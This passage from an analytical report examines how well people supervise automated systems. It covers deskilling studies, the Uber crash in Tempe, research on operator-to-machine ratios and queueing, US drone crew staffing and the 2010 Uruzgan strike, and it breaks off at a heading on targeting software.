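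### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Bainbridge's claim about fading skill has had less direct testing in real workplaces. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, is a prominent case from medicine. Four Polish centers had introduced software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The study compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

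Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the software caused it, but the study cannot establish that because it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost skill, or they may have kept it but searched less carefully because they had come to expect a prompt. Retraining would address a loss of skill but would do little for doctors who were waiting for a prompt. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work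 with or without the software, then test both groups unaided.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin used random assignment to study how AI affects learning new skills, rather than losing existing ones. They asked 52 software developers, mostly early in their careers, to complete programming tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and those without it averaged 67 percent. The assistant saved about two minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to check machine-written code.

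The developers were randomly assigned access to the assistant, so that access probably caused the gap. The trial is good evidence for Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by working on it. However, it covered only one session and cannot show whether the gap would persist over months of work. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so that comparison has the same weakness as the Polish study. More curious people may both ask more questions and learn more.

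### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, and the other recorded the system's behavior and could help watch the road. In the fall of 2017, the company removed the second person, so nobody was there to notice if the operator's attention slipped.

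The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber had designed it to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator, Vasquez, was supposed to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television program on her phone and had looked toward it for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the crash.

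The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by the phone. It added that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The company had cameras in the cars but rarely reviewed the footage. According to the NTSB, removing the second operator made this lack of supervision worse. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez, whose job fit Bainbridge's description of "very boring but very responsible" work, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

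The crash supports only part of her argument. The car had been driving itself for just 19 minutes, so a long watch is not the obvious explanation. Nothing suggests that Vasquez had forgotten how to brake, so more driving practice would not have helped. The mistake was to assume that one person, mostly unobserved, would keep watching a car that usually drove well. A single crash cannot show that a second person would have prevented the death, since two bored people can distract each other. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on ordinary drivers as mixed, though some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself.

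### Whether more automation makes failure worse

If Bainbridge is right, the more of the work a machine does, the worse people should cope when it fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A machine that recommends an action is more automated than one that only displays information, and a machine that carries out the action is more automated still.

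Researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. More automation tended to go with better routine performance but worse performance after a failure. This is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People's awareness of what was happening also tended to decline as automation increased, with an average of −0.29.

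The effect was much stronger (0.68 and −0.90) in six experiments that compared machines that only analyzed information with machines that also chose what to do. This suggests that people who may have to take over should keep making some of the decisions. But the evidence is a small group of experiments that the researchers singled out after seeing the overall pattern. The method also ranks results by whether they were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of an effect but little about its size.

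In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students doing laboratory tasks they had learned in a few hours. Only four of the experiments used anyone else. They compare these experiments with early results from their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale control-room simulator.

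| Participants | Routine performance with more automation | Performance after automation failed | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their specialty | Worse | Not given | No effect |
| Active-duty military personnel | No effect | Not given | No effect |
| Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Airline pilots | Better | Not given | Not given |
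| Nuclear operators | No effect | Not given | Better |

The pattern in the student experiments does not appear here, and the nuclear operators' awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the prediction. These results are a good reason not to apply the 2014 averages to a control room, but a weaker reason to reject the lumberjack effect, because only one row of the table includes a result from after the automation failed.

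Jamieson and Skraaning later published their experiment as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accept in their title that the degree of automation made no difference, but dispute that the experiment tested what happens in a real failure. The question remains open. To settle it, researchers would need to put enough professionals through realistic, unexpected failures. Such experiments are expensive, and researchers can surprise each participant only a few times.

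Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a single scale of automation is useful to designers. They describe a 2014 workshop on oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone had found such scales helpful, and nobody said yes. The Defense Science Board had also recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. This criticism weakens the meta-analysis more than it weakens the argument of Bainbridge, who did not use a scale and said that the right remedy depended on the process, its speed and the cost of stopping it.

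Better displays might help. Transparency, which lets operators see what the automation is doing, reduces the problems that come with a high degree of automation, according to slides hosted by NASA. The 2014 meta-analysis looked for this benefit and did not find it, but it had too few studies to rule it out.

### Human variability as an asset

Another objection is that this whole line of research addresses the wrong question. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker are safety researchers who have long criticized their field, human factors, for treating people as unreliable machine parts. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024), they argue that the field uses training, procedures, design and automation to try to suppress variation in how people work. Yet real conditions never quite match what designers imagined, and systems keep running because people adapt.

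In one study of operating rooms, a new monitoring system did not suit heart surgery. Before each operation, technicians connected the cables, labeled the channels, reset the sensors and rearranged the display. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. A manager who looked only at the finished display would have credited the equipment with work that the technicians did.

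The other main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing everyone on board. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and did not tell them about software that could push the nose down. Here the pilots lacked the knowledge that would have let them adapt.

The objection improves on Bainbridge in one respect, because it accounts for the small corrections that workers make all the time. Her operator matters mainly when the automation fails. Intervention rates can miss these corrections because nobody logs them as failures, so a company that removes the workers may discover only afterwards how much they were doing. But the paper relies on examples and doesn't estimate how often human adaptation prevents harm or how often it causes it. Some departures from the job as its designers imagined it are dangerous, such as watching television at the wheel.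 Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation must stay within limits, and finding those limits requires the kind of measurement that vigilance researchers do.

### What is left of the ironies

Bainbridge's best-supported claim is that designers cannot leave a person the tasks they did not automate and assume that those tasks will get done. Mackworth's clock, the 1993 simulator and the Tempe crash all support it, for somewhat different reasons. Her statement that monitoring is "humanly impossible" goes too far, since people in the experiments still caught half or more of the signals after long watches. If a company knows what share of faults a supervisor misses, it can add a second check, slow the machine down, or make it stop when its confidence is low. It cannot use these safeguards sensibly if it assumes that the supervisor misses nothing, or has never measured how much she misses.

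Bainbridge's well-known argument about training applies only where a person must take over, the takeover needs skill that fades, and there is no safe way to stop. A pilot or a reactor operator may meet all three conditions, but the remote operator of a delivery robot mostly does not, because the robot can wait on the pavement. The evidence that experienced workers lose such skills is weaker than the evidence that beginners fail to acquire them, so Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators looks especially sound. A firm that staffs its control room with people who once did the job by hand may see good results for years and learn little about how their replacements will perform.

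One inexpensive way to give operators more practice is to assign each of them more machines. If every machine needs a takeover once every 10,000 hours, an operator responsible for 20 of them will handle about 3.5 takeovers a year instead of one every six years. But she can give each machine only one-twentieth of the attention, and eventually two will need takeovers at the same time.

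## How many systems one person can supervise

The number of machines one operator can supervise depends on how long each one runs without her and how long it occupies her when it needs help. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* combines these two quantities in a formula that later researchers have corrected but kept.

### The fan-out formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring it back to that level, including time spent working out what is wrong. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that travels in one compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for a new direction. Its neglect time is how long it takes to reach the next obstacle.

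Each machine goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the operator for IT of that cycle. The number of machines she can serve is the whole cycle divided by the part that needs her:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1

If a machine runs alone for 9 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 1 minute of help (its interaction time), its fan-out, the number of such machines one person can supervise, is 9/1 + 1 = 10. While the first machine runs, the operator spends a minute on each of the other nine, then returns to the first when it needs help again. For one person to serve 20 delivery robots, as in Seoul, neglect time must be at least 19 times interaction time. If a request takes 2 minutes, each robot must run for at least 38 minutes between requests.

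These numbers are upper limits, reached only if the machines need help in perfect rotation and the operator never pauses. Her utilization, the share of working time she is busy, would then be 100 percent.

Neglect time is also easy to inflate. A designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it then takes longer to reach its destination too. A more capable robot may run for longer but need such elaborate instructions that the operator gains nothing. An operator who distrusts the robot will step in before the robot needs help. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older fan-out models are too optimistic partly because they mix up what the robot can do with how people behave.

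### Waiting and noticing

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for delays. A drone that needs help waits while the operator works out what to do with it, which they count as part of interaction time. It may also have to wait while she deals with another drone, or because she has not noticed that anything is wrong. They add these last two waits together as WT:

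fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the machines in the earlier example wait an average of 30 seconds in line and 90 seconds for the operator to notice them, fan-out falls from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

The correction is rough. While one machine waits, the operator is working on another, so the formula reflects the machines' idle time more than how she spends hers. Waits also get longer as the fleet grows, and Cummings and Mitchell measured them only with four drones. They present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

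In their experiment, 12 people, most of them officers or cadets, trained for 90 to 120 minutes. Each then supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The software had four versions, each used by three people. The simplest version showed a table of times, and the most automated version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

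Problems that nobody had noticed accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The 36 percent applies to the version with the veto, so automating the routine actions did not eliminate the problem. People whose software recommended schedule changes struggled most, because they became absorbed in perfecting the timetable and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, which is too few to rank the designs with confidence. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is more reliable, because it did not depend on the version.

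### Too much work and too little

A larger experiment linked these lapses to workload. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested 74 people on a simulated mixed team of unmanned vehicles. The busier the operators were, the longer vehicles waited because of operator inattention. A computer model of the task predicted the results better when it included this relationship. A planner who assumes that operators react equally fast at every workload will therefore overestimate what a busy operator can do.

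Supervisors can also have too little work and become distracted. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people spend four hours supervising simulated drones that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants were distracted almost half of the time. Each person had four drones, which needed human input 5 percent of the time, but most people found things to do in the simulation 11 percent of the time, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*.

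The best performer paid the most attention, so the results do not quite support the MIT News report that people performed better with a little distraction. The runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. This shows that some people can look away and still return in time, but not that looking away helped them, because the researchers did not assign anyone to be distracted.

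In a British experiment reported in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people, whom Coventry University describes as experienced drivers, monitored three to nine simulated self-driving vehicles in a suburban setting. They only had to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to a separate operator. They did this best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a while. With only three, they tended to micromanage and handed over vehicles that needed no help.

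How many systems one person can supervise depends on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, which drew on experienced drone operators, found that one person could monitor the health and status of up to 15 aircraft but could manage the missions and cameras or other payloads of no more than three. If a company advertises a ratio of 15 to 1, the workload could be comfortable or impossible, depending on which of these tasks the operator has to do.

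### The 70 percent ceiling

Planners often use a rule that operators should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis) traces the rule to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who simulated air traffic control and found that delays rose rapidly as busy time went from 65 to 75 percent. Cummings and Guerlain found a similar limit in 2007 among people redirecting cruise missiles, and it appeared again in a 2010 drone study.

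Queueing theory explains part of this pattern. If requests reach one operator at random and take varying times to handle, the average wait is *U* ÷ (1 − *U*) times the average handling time, where *U* is utilization. If requests take two minutes on average, the average wait is 2 minutes at 50 percent utilization, almost 5 minutes at 70 percent and 18 minutes at 90 percent. The wait grows faster as utilization rises, with no sudden jump, and would do so even if the operator never tired.

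Lee, Kolling and Lewis looked for a level of utilization at which the trend in human error changes abruptly and did not find one. In their experiment, 28 students from one university set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, working for one to four minutes at a time between short breaks. Errors rose in a roughly straight line, from about 28 percent of decisions at one-third utilization to about 36 percent at 90 percent. But the researchers restarted their utilization calculation at each break, and every stretch of work ended at 90 percent. High utilization therefore meant mostly that a student had gone a few minutes without a rest, so the results provide little evidence about someone who is busy for 70 or 90 percent of a whole shift.

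Seventy percent is a sensible planning figure, but nobody has shown that performance collapses at that level in every job. Operators may perform well at higher levels if their machines can wait safely, but 70 percent may be far too high if a ten-second delay could kill someone.

In *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations*, Cummings, Li and colleagues (2020) add a lower limit of 30 percent, below which they expect boredom. They simulated a regional highway dispatch center in North Carolina, where one dispatcher was busy for 76 percent of an ordinary shift. A few extra tasks involving autonomous vehicles raised this to 82 percent. Adding a second dispatcher just for those vehicles left the first busy for 76 percent of the shift and the second for 15 percent. When the two shared all the work, each was busy for about 54 percent of the shift, more than half of the original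 82 percent because they also had to coordinate. The researchers had to guess how often autonomous vehicles would need attention, so the comparison between the two arrangements is more useful than the exact percentages.

### A shared pool of operators

Remote operators can share work in the same way, with each taking the next request from any machine. Suppose 10 operators serve 200 machines, each machine sends one request an hour, and each request takes 2 minutes to handle. The requests take 200 × 2 = 400 minutes of work an hour. The operators have 600 minutes available, so utilization is 67 percent.

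Now suppose it rains and each of the 200 machines starts to need help twice an hour. That makes 400 requests an hour, but 10 operators can handle only 300, so the backlog grows by 100 an hour. If the requests are items for review and the system keeps producing them, the backlog grows for as long as the rain lasts. If they come from vehicles that stop until someone answers, the backlog levels off, because a stopped vehicle makes no new requests. At that point about 150 vehicles are running, 10 are getting help and 40 are waiting. A quarter of the fleet is then stopped, even though the control room might look stable, with every operator working steadily.

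Utilization is an average, so even at 67 percent, more requests will sometimes arrive at once than there are free operators. The Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan staffing, calculates the probability that all operators will be busy when a new request arrives from the number of operators and the amount of incoming work. For the 10 operators at 67 percent, that probability is about 17 percent, and the average wait among delayed requests is 36 seconds.

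If each operator instead had her own 20 machines, utilization would still be 67 percent. But two-thirds of requests would arrive while their operator was busy, and those would wait six minutes on average. A machine could be stuck in one operator's line while another operator was idle. Pooling prevents this, and it works better as the pool grows. By the formula, a pool of 100 operators with 26 machines per operator would be busy 87 percent of the time, yet a request would be less likely to wait than in a pool of 10 operators with 20 machines per operator. However, the formula leaves out fatigue, and 87 percent is well above the maximum that planners use.

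Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied the formula to every car in the United States. If all of them drove themselves and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 operators across all shifts would be enough. Making the tolerated failure rate ten million times lower added only 6.3 percent to the staff, because random variation in demand almost averages out across so many cars. The length and frequency of requests mattered much more. Ten-minute requests would roughly double the number of operators, and five-minute requests every 44 hours would raise it to 166,328.

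Goodall derived the 397 hours from the rate at which Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode in California in 2018. That rate doesn't measure how often driverless cars ask for advice, but he had no better measure. His staffing would keep operators busy for about 95 percent of the peak hour. In a footnote, he reports a reviewer's warning that such work might need shorter shifts than the 12 hours he assumed.

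### When every machine asks at once

All these calculations assume that requests are independent, meaning that one machine's need for help does not change the chance that another will need it. Pooling works because, at any moment, the machines that don't need help offset those that do. A storm, a failed software update or a network fault can make all the machines request help at once, as a blackout in San Francisco did with driverless taxis.

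If all 200 machines in the example ask for help at once, the 10 operators need 40 minutes to answer them, even if each request still takes only two minutes. With ten times as many machines and operators, the wait is the same if every machine asks at once, since 100 operators facing 2,000 requests also need 40 minutes. The larger pool does help when the problem is local. If the fleet is spread evenly over ten cities and only one is affected, the other nine would occupy about 60 of the 100 operators, and the remaining 40 could clear the affected city's requests in 10 minutes.

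Goodall tested a sudden emergency by adding a million cars to the roads at the busiest hour. In the worse of his two cases, 57 percent of requests had to wait, but only for eight seconds on average. The test was fairly mild, because a million cars was an increase of only about 4 to 6 percent and each car still needed help at the usual rate. His later paper, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024), considers a harder case, in which a government blocks automated driving across a city and every car needs a remote driver. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment, against 19,072 operators in the whole country, of whom fewer than 6,000 would be at work at one time.

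*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) modeled a less extreme version, in which a taxi fleet's requests arrive in groups of 100, 250 or 500. Even with groups of 500, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would need at most 1,000 operators, which the paper takes as a sign that remote operation can be efficient. But a fleet that needs nearly one operator per vehicle saves little labor, so a company that wants the savings has to accept long waits on bad days. In *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024) conclude that there is still no valid answer to how many vehicles one operator can reliably supervise. They say that estimating peak loads requires knowing when faults are independent and when they cluster, as in convoys or widespread bad weather.

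### Ways to raise the ratio

The ten operators who face 400 requests an hour can get back to 67 percent utilization in five ways, which differ in how much they leave for a person to decide.

| Method | Change that restores 67 percent | Effect on human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Better machines | Each machine meets half as many situations it cannot handle | Preserved for the difficulties that remain |
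| Faster handling | A request takes one minute | Preserved if better tools save the time, weakened if operators think less |
| Fewer requests | The software asks half as often without becoming more capable | Removed from the cases it no longer sends |
| More staff | Twenty operators share the work | Preserved |
| Automated triage | Software settles the half of requests that it rates as routine | Removed from those cases, preserved for the rest |

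Of these options, only hiring more staff leaves every request with a person and gives that person just as long to answer it. Companies also have the most reason to avoid it, because it lowers the number of machines per operator from 20 to 10. The fleet can grow, but the ratio improves only to the extent that a larger pool of operators wastes less time.

Faster handling is harder to judge from outside. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, operators dealt with each drone faster when the software recommended changes or carried out actions itself, because it had taken over some of their work. They were not faster when it only displayed the same information as a timeline. Pressure to hurry also creates a risk, since Grabbe and colleagues note that the chance of human error depends on how much time the operator has.

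Triage that only puts urgent requests first takes no decisions away from people, though it affects who waits. When triage closes requests, operators lose those decisions and cannot correct mistakes unless someone sends them a sample of the closed cases. A veto falls between the two. The drone operators who had 30 seconds to stop a weapon from firing kept the authority to decide, but the software treated silence as consent, even when an operator was busy with another drone.

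## Military drones and AI-assisted targeting

The US Air Force uses roughly 200 people to keep one drone over one area, whereas one person supervised four simulated drones in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell. The Air Force's main armed drones have been the Predator, retired in 2018, and the larger Reaper. A pilot, usually at a base in the United States, flies the aircraft over a satellite link while a sensor operator controls its cameras. Clausen reports in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* that the whole operation draws on more than 30 Air Force career fields, including maintenance and weather forecasting.

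### The people behind one patrol

The Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols, also called combat lines. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, defines a combat line as the ability to keep a drone over a region almost continuously for 24 hours, including the flights there and back. One patrol therefore needs several aircraft. The Guardian's 2015 graphic *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* lists four aircraft and staff totaling 212 people.

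| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 (10 for the mission, 4 for takeoff and landing) |
| Sensor operators | 14 (10 for the mission, 4 for takeoff and landing) |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Video crew | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Weapons tactics | 16 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Total | 212 |

The launch crews work near the war zone. They get each aircraft into the air, hand control to the mission crew in the United States, and take it back for landing. Of the 77 maintenance workers, 55 appear to belong to the launch site, where the aircraft are. Pilots and sensor operators make up only 13 percent of the total.

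The Air Force's own figure is lower than the Guardian's. The service needed about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper patrol and about 260 for a Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone that flies much higher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. The Guardian's count is 173 without the leadership, but the Air Force figure has no breakdown, so the match may be a coincidence. *Drone, Inc*, by CorpWatch, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses, gives higher maximums of 180 and 500.

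About 160 of the 260 people behind a Global Hawk patrol are imagery analysts, so the patrol would still need most of its staff even if the aircraft flew itself perfectly. An Air Force spokesman warned against comparing the two aircraft directly because the Global Hawk collects far more information. But that difference makes the comparison useful, because it shows that the labor depends heavily on how much the sensors collect.

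Few of the 212 people are watching the ground at any one time. The mission crew on duty consists of a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, who passes information between the crew and the analysts. If it takes 5 to 10 people to staff each analyst's post around the clock, the video crew of 30 fills three to six posts, so six to nine people are watching at once, including the mission crew.

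### Ten people per aircraft

In 2018 Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, then head of Air Force training, gave a much smaller number of 10 people to fly one unmanned aircraft, compared with a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in a crewed squadron, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*. The first Predators had needed 13 people.

The 10 appears to be what the Air Force calls a crew ratio. The Air Force assigned 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators to each Predator or Reaper patrol, so the crews alone came to 20 people (Norton, 2016, *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*). Ten people per post is twice the about five that ordinary shift arithmetic suggests, because the ratio also leaves room for administrative duties and professional education. The ratio may still have been too low. Air Force officials told GAO (2014) that the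 ratio set in 2008 for some units left out part of their work.

Kwast's comparison makes drones look more wasteful than they are. The drone ratio divides crews by patrols, while the ratio for crewed aircraft divides crews by aircraft. A drone patrol has four aircraft, so its 10 mission crews come to 2.5 per aircraft, much closer to the 1.5 for crewed aircraft. A crewed aircraft also spends far less time in the air. If each could spend three hours a day over an area, a 24-hour watch would take eight aircraft and, at 1.5 crews each, 12 crews. Neither ratio includes the maintenance workers and analysts who make up most of the 170 or 212 people.

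This limits how much the Air Force can reduce staffing by giving each crew more aircraft. In a demonstration in late 2023, Air Force Special Operations Command had one crew control three Reapers at once. If crews could do that all the time, a patrol would need about 13 fewer pilots and sensor operators, or 6 to 8 percent of its staff. Analysts would still have three streams of video to watch.

### Shortages and fatigue

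For years the Air Force could not fill all its drone crew positions. GAO found that in September 2019 it had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 funded positions and 919 sensor operators for 1,277. The number of pilots had grown by 45 percent in four years, but the number of pilot positions had grown almost as fast, so the pilot shortage only fell from 22 to 20 percent.

The main training unit, in New Mexico, was supposed to end the shortage, but it was short of instructors too. It had filled only 110 of its 147 pilot instructor positions, and the Air Force had set that total for a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 days. Contractors gave 53 percent of the instruction and active-duty staff gave 27 percent, leaving 20 percent untaught. The Air Force temporarily cut about 15 percent of the training.

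GAO also held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators. In 12 of them, participants said it was hard to get enough sleep. Their shifts rotated every five to eight weeks, although the Air Force had planned to rotate them every four to six months. One participant described an internal survey in which people on long stretches of night duty slept three or four hours and then flew for 8 to 12 hours. Crew members who have not rested are supposed to say so and stay off duty, but health officials at one base said crews often misreported their rest. Participants in one focus group agreed and explained that they did not want to leave the work to their colleagues.

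These groups show how a staffing shortage can weaken a safety rule even when nobody changes it, because a tired pilot who follows the rule adds to someone else's shift. They were not a representative sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how common exhaustion was.

By May 2024 the Air Force had told GAO that it had enough drone personnel, because of high retention, and enough instructors, according to an update to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*. The Air Force's statement covers staffing levels but not how much sleep personnel get. It also leaves out the analysts, whom GAO's focus groups did not cover.

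### From the camera to the commander

The analysts' work resembles Mackworth's clock test more closely than the pilots' does. *Reaping the rewards* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2015) draws on interviews with contractors who analyzed drone video for the Air Force. The analysts said very little happened 80 to 85 percent of the time. Those at Hurlburt Field, a base in Florida, worked 12-hour shifts and had to persuade a colleague to take over before going to the bathroom.

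An observation passes through several people before it reaches someone who can order a strike. One analyst watches the video. Another, the screener, decides whether to type the observation into a chat channel, and a third compares the images with maps and other data. The drone's crew reads the chat, and the mission intelligence coordinator makes sure they miss nothing important. When the drone is supporting soldiers, the pilot radios an air controller on the ground, who advises the ground commander.

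At each step, somebody can catch an error or introduce one. A contractor whom the Bureau calls John said that crews would interpret anything he typed "in the most hostile way" and that it was hard to take back, so he tried to say as little as he safely could. The contractors disagreed about how much power they had once a commander had authorized force. John said that the crew might cut the screener out when events moved fast, because the video reached the analysts slightly late. Another said that analysts could, in some circumstances, tell the crew to abort. Analysts seem to have overseen some strikes and only supplied information for others, depending on the unit and the moment.

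### The Uruzgan strike

On February 21, 2010, US aircraft attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The attack killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). A US Special Forces team was searching the village of Khod, and its commander believed that the vehicles were bringing insurgents to attack the team.

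A Predator crew in Nevada, analysts in Florida, the crew of a gunship and the soldiers on the ground all tracked the convoy for more than four hours (Cloud, 2011, *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*). HuffPost's *Kill Chain* puts the Florida team at six people: a coordinator, two screeners, two video analysts and a geospatial analyst. The chief screener worked for SAIC, a defense contractor. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, was surprised to learn that a civilian had played such a central part, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported.

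*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory published by Geographical Imaginations, uses McHale's interviews and the transcripts to follow the reports minute by minute. Some of the reports changed as they passed from the analysts to the air controller on the ground.

| Time | What the analysts reported | What the crew told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | A possible weapon, "possible rifle" |
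| 5:36 to 5:38 | At least one child, then two children | "Two possible children" |
| 7:10 to 7:19 | The convoy was leaving the area and was too far away to be flanking US forces | Not the analysts' view; the road was now turning back south |
| After 7:30 | 21 military-age males, no women, two possible children | The same, with the crew's own estimate that the children were in their "early teens" |

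The pilot later told McHale that the crew would call something "possible" if the screener reported it and they were not sure. That rule is reasonable, but the crew applied it unevenly, disputing the report of children and immediately passing on the report of a weapon. At 5:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without asking the analysts. Later he expected the chat to match what he had just said on the radio. The analysts were supposed to supply expert judgments for him to pass on, but he had begun to treat their judgments as confirmation of his own.

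Their most important message was about the convoy's direction. Shortly before seven, the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The chief screener wrote that it seemed to be evading the area and then, more urgently, that it was too far from US forces to be flanking them. The mission intelligence coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. Nobody passed the screener's view to the air controller, and she could not contact him herself. The pilot told McHale that he had been making the safest calls for the troops on the ground. Soldiers might die if he missed an attack, and that risk probably seemed more pressing to him than the risk to the people in the vehicles.

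The analysts also made mistakes, reporting no women although there were women in the convoy. During the night the Florida team had doubled every position, but the additional analysts were watching the same narrow, infrared video from the same aircraft, so they were likely to miss the same things. Analysts with a different view of the scene could have corrected them.

The special operations command post in Kandahar could see the drone's video and read the chat. But the officer in charge that night had been in the job for three weeks, and his more senior colleagues were asleep. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he told McHale. He did not wake anyone or consult a lawyer. The officer who replaced him in the morning noticed that the vehicles were moving away and went to get a lawyer. Around 8:20 a colonel at Bagram, the headquarters above Kandahar, called the Kandahar commander and made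 it clear that he wanted a strike.

Meanwhile, the ground commander had requested aircraft as a precaution, but by the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become a report of a battle in progress. They took off believing that dozens of Taliban were closing in on US soldiers.

The official findings put much of the blame on the Predator crew, for inaccurate reporting and for ignoring or downplaying evidence that the convoy was not hostile. They also blamed command posts for failing to give the ground commander the analysis he needed. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. This was an unusually forceful rebuke, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

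Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer needs both knowledge and the power to act on it. In Uruzgan, these were split between the chief screener, who knew that the convoy was leaving but could only type a message, and the ground commander, who could call off the attack but did not know what she had written. The screeners' messages could reach him only through the Predator crew, which had already made up its mind, or through the command post in Kandahar, where the night officer was only watching. Twice as many screeners would still have depended on the same two routes. A direct line from the screener to the air controller would have required no extra staff and might have helped more.

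Uruzgan is one case, and it is well documented because it ended so badly. When an analyst's doubts stop a strike, there is usually no investigation or public transcript, so this case does not establish how often the chain works.

### Software that proposes targets

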